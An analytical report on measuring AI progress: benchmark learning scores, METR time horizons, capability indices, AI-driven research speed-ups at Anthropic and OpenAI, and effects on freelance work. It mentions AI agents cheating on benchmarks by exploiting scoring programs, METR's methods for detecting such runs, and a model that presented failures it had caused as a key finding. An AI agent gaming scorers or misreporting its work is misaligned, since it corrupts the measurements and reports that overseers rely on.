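By autumn, agents had begun to benefit from practice on EBR-bench too. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a learning score, which Epoch AI introduced in late July:

learning score = best of the last two games in a run of ten − best of two games with no practice

Both parts use the better of two games, so luck affects them about equally. The difference between them measures how much eight practice games help. In July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three.

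This supports the view that newer models learn better from experience, but it can't confirm a three-month doubling, because a quantity that starts at zero has no doubling time. The improvement may also not be due to the models alone. In August, Epoch AI told agents more clearly that they had to discover the objectives themselves, and in September it added a scaffold that let several agents play at once.

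Total scores rose much more sharply because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a way to exploit one powerful card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. This makes total scores a poor guide to learning. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, the model got a perfect score in more than half its attempts. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broader learning rather than the discovery of a single trick.

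Generality Labs audited the benchmark for Epoch AI and concluded that its design held agents back, for example by letting their notes fill up with irrelevant details. Epoch AI kept most of the design because it wants to test how well agents manage their own notes, but it accepts that the scores probably understate what models could learn with more help. Changing only the memory settings made a difference of nearly three objectives for GPT-5.5, about as much as most of the October models gained from practice.

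ByteDance's trend could be tested in a similar way on models released after May 2026. If learning speed doubles every three months from Opus 4.8's release on May 28, it should reach twice that model's speed by late August and four times by late November. Running one new model three times on each of the 18 tasks, for two hours per run, would take 108 hours of agent time. Repeating the fresh-start experiment with GPT-5-Codex and a current model would take longer, but it would show whether newer agents benefit more from experience or just make better use of what they already know.

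## Time horizons and combined capability indices

The automation rate and EdgeBench's learning speed both come from scores with a maximum, so neither can double for long. METR's time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) and Epoch AI's capabilities index have no maximum. If AI capability is growing exponentially, the growth should be easier to follow on scales like these.

### How METR measures a time horizon

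The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. The measurement takes four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their times, counting only successful attempts.
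2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, with limits on its time and on the amount of text it can produce.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They write the curve as

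ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. α stands for the agent's ability, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall when a task gets twice as long. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

h = 2^(α/β)

As an invented example, suppose an agent has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes. Then α/β is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. On this curve, the agent has a 66% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 24% chance on eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is 26 minutes.

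The 128 minutes describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

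Under this formula, steady progress can also look exponential. If each new model adds 0.6 to α, the invented agent's successors have horizons of 256, 512 and 1,024 minutes. The horizon doubles each time as long as doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but if the doubling time stayed the same through both ranges, ability must have risen faster in the second.

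### Long horizons are hard to measure

A task can take a person a week or a year, so a time horizon can keep doubling without reaching a limit like the 100% maximum on a test score. It would become infinite if a model succeeded more than half the time however long the task was. METR requires a long task to be a single piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks.

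METR can measure a model's horizon well only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. By May 2026 its suite had too few, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which amounts to more than a year of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

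The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

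The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. These people would finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

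Another possible source of error is cheating, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for these runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. If they miss some, the estimated horizon will be too long. In the invented example, correcting a success rate of 60% to 50% would shorten the horizon by more than a third because the curve is flat. Missed cheating would also make the trend too steep if newer models cheat more often or hide it better.

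### A doubling time of 3.6 months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on newly added, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

A rise from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is slower than 3.6 months, but the two horizons come from different tasks, so the fitted trend is the better guide. METR's earlier estimates were longer:

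| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | From 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, old tasks | From 2023 | 5.4 months |
| January 2026, revised tasks | From 2023 | 4.3 months |
| November 2026 | Up to the latest public models | About 3.6 months |

The doubling time seems to shrink from each row to the next, but part of the decline comes from changes in measurement. METR (2026) published both January estimates side by side, and the revised tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. Over the whole period from 2019, the revision left the doubling time almost unchanged at about 6.5 months.

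The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure. Horizons therefore appear to have grown faster since about 2024, with little change in pace during 2026. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a large share of computing budgets went to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but the November result shows no slowdown so far.

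METR also found that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. That test predates almost all the progress of 2025 and 2026, so it can't rule out a shrinking doubling time since then.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. In one, they had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. These verbal grades show improvement, but a doubling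 time can't be calculated from them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### Why time horizons don't fit freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) includes the hours that professionals spent on its projects, so the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from it. The attempt failed because agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer.

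A time horizon exists only if an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is zero in METR's formula, task length has no effect on the odds of success, so an agent that completes 16% of short projects also completes 16% of long ones, and no length gives it a 50% chance. If β is negative, the formula still returns a number, but it is the length above which the agent succeeds more than half the time, whereas a time horizon is the length below which it does.

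CAIS attributes the result to the variety of the projects. AI agents still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick work for a professional, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. METR's tasks are much more alike, so longer ones are usually harder.

The data may be too poor to show a weak relationship between project length and agents' success, because the freelancers reported their own hours and agents still complete few projects. A strong relationship should have shown up anyway. With the β of 0.6 from the invented example, an agent's odds of success would be 11 times as high on a three-hour project as on a 48-hour one.

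Software horizons are a poor guide to other work. The median RLI project took a professional 11.5 hours. If a 27-hour horizon applied to these projects, the best models would complete well over half of them, but the best score reported in October was about a fifth. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

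METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the time horizons were longer or shorter. Such trends may also exist in architecture or animation, but detecting them would require comparing short and long tasks within each field. The RLI has only about ten projects in each category, too few for this comparison.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because each starts out too hard and later becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

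Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. With a slope of one, the easy test is two units below A's capability and the hard test is level with it. Model B has been tested only on the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above A. It should score about 95% on the easy test. Chains of such overlaps connect models that share no benchmark, including models released years apart.

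The method finds only differences between scores, so Epoch AI has to choose the numbers on the scale. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities. Like the Celsius scale, the index has no true zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ECI scores have no meaningful doubling time.

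Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index rose linearly over time, even though they did not use release dates to calculate it. A typical model's odds of success on a given question therefore multiply by about the same factor each year, so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the odds. Whether capability itself grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale, a difficulty Lewis raised about all such measures.

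Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a straight line on the index and an exponential rise in the horizon describe the same progress, and the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a sixteenfold longer horizon. Naam also argues from company usage data that horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

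A steeper line on the index would correspond to a shorter doubling time. In spring 2026, Epoch AI looked for such a steepening in four measures and found it in three, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Those three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and AI companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no steepening, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

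### Faster progress inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public results center on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. If five index points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the time horizon of Anthropic's models now doubles in roughly half the time it used to.

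Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they worked 12 times as fast, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had already cited a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

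Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR also considers much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

### One step or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos, released in spring 2026, scored far above its predecessors, but scores from Anthropic's public models alone also fit a simpler account, a single jump with progress at the old rate before and after it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord estimates the speed-up at 1.4 times.

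A hypothetical index shows why this is hard to settle. It rises 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points in the following year.

| Explanation | Steady gain that year | One-time jump | Forecast gain in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope only | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Some of each | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| One step only | 10 | 9 | 10 |

All three explanations give the same total after a year, but their forecasts differ by almost a factor of two. Models that came after the jump are the best way to distinguish the explanations. METR had scores for three such models that Anthropic has not released, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended between July and October. The documentation of Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of 1.7, and adding new models raised it to 1.9.

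Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out a single jump. They do make it less likely, since the scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos. But three models trained within a few months provide little data for measuring a slope, and Ord's mixture of a jump and a smaller speed-up remains possible. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. That may be true, but the public would then have to give weight to evidence it can't see.

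Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when METR compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, and METR accepts that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and ended up convinced by it.

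The AECI could also understate progress. It relies on checkable tasks, and its mathematics scores have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has reached its own threshold of two years' progress in one year, a conclusion based partly on what it expects from its next models.

### Similar doubling times for different things

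The doubling time of METR's time horizon for public models has been roughly constant since about 2024. Since 2019, it has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, apparently in a single step. The AECI suggests another drop in doubling time in October 2025, but only for one company. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks the speed-up at Anthropic might itself be increasing. The public scores are not yet enough to show whether Anthropic's doubling time is still shrinking or fell once and then settled.

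METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the three months that ByteDance found for learning speed and the nearly four months for the top RLI score during that benchmark's first year. The similarity is weak evidence that all three reflect the same growth, because a doubling means something different on each scale.

Suppose an agent's log odds of success rise by one-sixth each month on every task. On tasks that it rarely completes, its success rate doubles about every 4.2 months. Under METR's formula with a β of 0.6, its time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so the two measures appear to agree. But the horizon would double every 1.8 months if β were 0.3, and every 7.2 months if β were 1.2. The agent's progress is identical in all three cases. The horizon's doubling time varies because β reflects how task length relates to difficulty, which depends on the tasks METR chose.

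The measures also include many of the same models, so one strong release from Anthropic or OpenAI can raise several trends at once. It would be better evidence of a common cause if different measures changed pace at the same time. So far the timing doesn't match well. Growth sped up around 2024 for time horizons and in October 2025 for the AECI, while the largest jump on the RLI came in July 2026, together with a new scaffold and a larger budget.

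## Evidence from workplaces and the freelance market

Most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) came from freelancers on Upwork. If AI agents are quickly getting better at this work, Upwork clients might be hiring fewer people, and the effect should be growing. Demand has fallen for some kinds of freelance work, but the decline began well before RLI scores rose.

### Demand for freelancers since ChatGPT

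The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* covers a study of 1.4 million listings on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, listings for work that is easy to automate fell 21% compared with listings for manual-intensive work. Writing listings fell the most, by about 30% within eight months, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). More than two years later, the best agent completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. The RLI did not capture this early effect, partly because it excludes writing.

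SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a longer study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, and found about 7% less demand in the categories most exposed to AI. Freelancers' profiles, education, work history and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, while their hourly rates became more predictive. Clients may have come to see these freelancers as more interchangeable. The 7% figure compares demand before and after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew as models improved.

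Such studies also rely on ratings of which work is exposed to AI, and these ratings can be unreliable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which three recent AI models rated occupations by the same rules. The average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models.

The platforms' own figures are more recent. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median RLI project at $200. The value of transactions on Upwork fell about 4%, to $966 million, in the second quarter of 2026. On Fiverr, a rival platform, active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September, while spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373. Together, these Fiverr figures imply that total spending fell by about 18%, although IT Business Net takes the higher spending per buyer as a sign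 that the money hasn't vanished.

Reports disagree about which freelancers lost the most work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) says that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. GigRadar (2026), which sells tools to Upwork freelancers, reports that expert-level jobs fell by 19.1% in the second quarter and entry-level jobs by 10.9%. The different periods may explain part of the conflict.

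GigRadar also found that work delivered as a single file fell by 19.9%, while work that needs a live human fell by only 1.6%. RLI projects are much closer to single-file work, and the benchmark excludes most work that needs a live human. We would expect this difference if AI were replacing the kind of work that the RLI tests, but one quarter of data from one vendor is weak evidence.

### Larger budgets for AI-related projects

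OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study on November 10, 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports shifting demand for freelance services, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main numbers. Among fixed-price postings in the same line of work and month, AI-related ones had budgets about 52% higher. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers recorded about 41% more hours in the first 90 days if the work was AI-related.

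AI-related projects therefore seem to be bigger rather than better paid per hour. Working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would earn 43% more, close to the 52% difference in budgets, though the figures come from different sets of contracts.

The study doesn't show that AI made these projects bigger. Adding a chatbot to an online shop takes more work than fixing a broken link, with or without AI's help. The study also compares AI-related projects with others, so it doesn't measure total demand. Both companies have an interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork takes a cut of freelancers' earnings. The data on prices and hours end in April 2026, before the release of Fable 5, the model behind the largest jump in RLI scores. Siddiq and Zhang's data end even earlier, so neither study can show whether Fable 5 affected the market.

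Upwork (2026) reported that freelancers started 90% more contracts in generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65%. But IT Business Net puts all AI-related work on the platform at roughly $330 million a year, less than a tenth of Upwork's volume, so even fast growth there can't yet offset a broad decline elsewhere.

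### How demand can grow while agents improve

When AI can do part of a job, a client may hire a freelancer for less time, but may also order more jobs because each one is cheaper. Suppose clients order 100 leaflets a month, each taking a designer ten hours. AI then cuts the designer's time to four hours per leaflet, and the price falls accordingly. Designers now work 40% fewer hours in total if clients order 150 leaflets a month, but 20% more if they order 300.

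PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (September 2026) reported a survey of 2,098 US consumers. Of those who needed digital or creative work, 57.5% used AI to do it themselves and 19.1% paid someone. Many of the people who used AI would otherwise have done the work by hand or gone without, so they would not all have hired a freelancer.

People inside companies also use ChatGPT for work that traditionally belongs to other occupations. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, classified a sample of more than 800,000 work messages to ChatGPT. Of the messages that didn't concern generic tasks such as writing emails, 43.5% involved another occupation's work, such as a salesperson analyzing customer data. Marketing tasks made up 8.9% of the messages from people in other fields, but design tasks made up only 1.7%.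 Design is a large part of the RLI, so the people replacing specialists with ChatGPT are mostly doing so in other kinds of work. The messages don't show whether the results were good enough to use.

AI also creates work for people who repair its output. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* reports that Freelancer.com's count of listings for such repairs rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. If AI drafts improve, some of this demand should disappear, so growth in freelance work isn't always a sign that AI is getting better.

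### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies are a good place to look for early effects, because their staff get the newest models first and know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Until June, the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

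OpenAI reported in a November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that the median researcher's daily use of agents had reached $2,400 at list prices in October, about four times the mid-August figure. Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean useful results, since the figure also includes agents that run all day without making progress.

Success rates are more informative. For the September report, an AI classifier looked at researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. In the November report, the estimated success rate for tasks that agents did on their own rose from March to October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

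These figures track real work over several months, so they are closer to a direct test of the benchmark trends than any freelance data. However, the tasks differed between March and October. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026).

Such a change could matter a lot because success varies between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the tasks, the rate would be 63% with no change in the agents. The September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown most, so a shift of this kind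 may have occurred. The overall rate could also understate agents' improvement if researchers came to trust them with harder tasks.

The success rates may be too high for another reason. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. The September report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

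Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer helped by a model from 2024. People still came up with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, although some researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

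In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data like these contradict the benchmark trends. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The corresponding benchmark-based estimates of the 80% time horizon are roughly six hours (41 times his Google figure) and nine hours (33 times his OpenAI figure). Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts from June to October.

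OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's curve through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
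| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success agrees with Naam's. The horizon also grew very slowly at that level, which supports his claim that the gap is widening. But at 50% success, the level METR usually reports, the horizon doubled in about five months. METR's doubling time for benchmark tasks is 3.6 months, so the gap also widened by this measure, though only by a factor of about 1.5 in seven months.

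The 80% estimates are much less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones it was fitted to. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed. Data from two dates also can't show whether the growth was exponential.

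The size of the gap is also uncertain. METR's task lengths reflect the time that generally skilled programmers need, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own projects. If the estimated lengths of their tasks reflect their own speed and the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. If horizons on real tasks kept pace with benchmark horizons that double every 3.6 months, the gap would close in six or seven months.

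Google published figures for only one period, so the claim that the gap is growing depends entirely on OpenAI's. Naam derived his benchmark horizons at 80% from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, using the five-point rule of thumb, rather than measuring them directly.

Naam is right that a horizon of many hours on benchmark tasks doesn't mean an agent can reliably do a job of that length at work. His stronger claim, that real improvement is far slower than the benchmarks suggest, depends on how much reliability one demands. Agents at OpenAI quickly became more likely to complete long tasks, but the tasks people could safely leave to them remained short.

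### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested AI models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. It assessed their work using a rubric listing what it would expect from a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items.

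That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the jobs, because by the standards that Hong and colleagues apply to people, the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low output limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report like this could satisfy many rubric items, such as clear charts and working code, and still be useless because its main conclusion is wrong.

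To see how different the two measures can be, suppose a job has ten essential items and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Rubric score | 65% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with all ten items right | 1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

In real work, an agent that does well on one item is more likely to do well on the others, so it would complete more jobs than the table suggests. The general pattern should still hold. Almost all the work fails as the rubric score rises from 65% to 80%, but most of it is acceptable by 95%. The RLI also counts only complete successes, so a steady improvement in quality could look like a sudden jump in the RLI score.

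Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed chart-making from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it holds the average score down, so a trend in that score would understate progress.

The study's judges knew exactly what good work looked like because they do this work themselves, but the study covers only five kinds of task at one small research organization. Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher, had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task he tried. A change from no completed tasks to one partly automated task is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

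### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The count of more than 100,000 job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the count includes only cuts that companies blamed on AI in regulatory filings.

The count shows that AI has become a common public explanation for layoffs, but not how many of the laid-off workers AI replaced. A company might blame AI because investors like to hear about automation, or because it sounds better than falling sales. It might also cut staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do the work later.

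AI can cause people to lose their jobs without doing any of their work. Upwork cut about a quarter of its staff in May 2026, while AI was reducing small contracts on its platform. A company in that position could truthfully blame AI for a layoff because its customers were using AI, even if its employees' work was no easier to automate than before.

The count can also be too low. It misses companies that replace people without saying so and those that stop hiring. It is especially poor at capturing freelance work, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer just stops posting jobs, with no layoff to announce.

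Employment records don't depend on stated motives. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Dominski and Lee that linked occupations' exposure to AI with US survey data. Between the winter of 2022–23 and the winter of 2024–25, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The association is large, but other changes may have affected the same occupations, and the period ends before the RLI existed.

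The Center for AI Safety built a dashboard that converts the Challenger count into lost wages for each state. The center acknowledges that the dashboard omits new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work, so the result is closer to a gross loss than to AI's overall effect on employment.

### Why effects can lag behind scores

Using an agent costs something even when it fails, because someone has to check the result. Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $200 for a project, or first spend $10 on an agent and $40 worth of time checking its work. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. With p as the agent's chance of success, the average cost in dollars is

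50 + (1 − p) · 200

| Agent's success rate | 2.5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per project | $245 | $230 | $210 | $200 | $150 | $90 |

In this example, the success rate can rise eightfold, from 2.5% to 20%, without giving the client any reason to use the agent. Above 25%, each further gain saves the client money. The effect on the market could therefore stay small for a long time and then grow quickly. In practice, it should appear earlier for some kinds of work, because clients can learn which tasks agents usually succeed at and use them only for those.

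A failed attempt can also be useful as a draft, though often less than clients expect. According to Search Engine Journal, one illustrator told the Guardian that a client had offered about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-made pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. An editor repairing a deck of about 100 AI-made tarot cards spent two to three hours on each card. At that pace, the whole deck would take at least 200 hours.

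Longer tasks also need supervision. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Someone who understands the work must therefore stay available, which limits the savings even when the agent succeeds.

Adoption also takes time, and Lund and colleagues stress that a company's decision to use a technology depends on much more than the technology's capabilities. An agent needs access to the right files and systems, and someone has to be responsible for its mistakes. But slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, says in its July release that adoption is "everywhere" while productivity gains remain hard to see. Most of the nearly 6,000 executives he and his colleagues surveyed reported little measurable impact so far.

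Even where agents work well, the remaining human work limits the total gain. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Suppose half of a 40-hour week goes to tasks that agents can speed up. If agents make those tasks ten times as fast, the week's work takes 22 hours. A further tenfold speedup on those tasks would cut the total only to 20.2 hours, raising the researcher's output by 9%.
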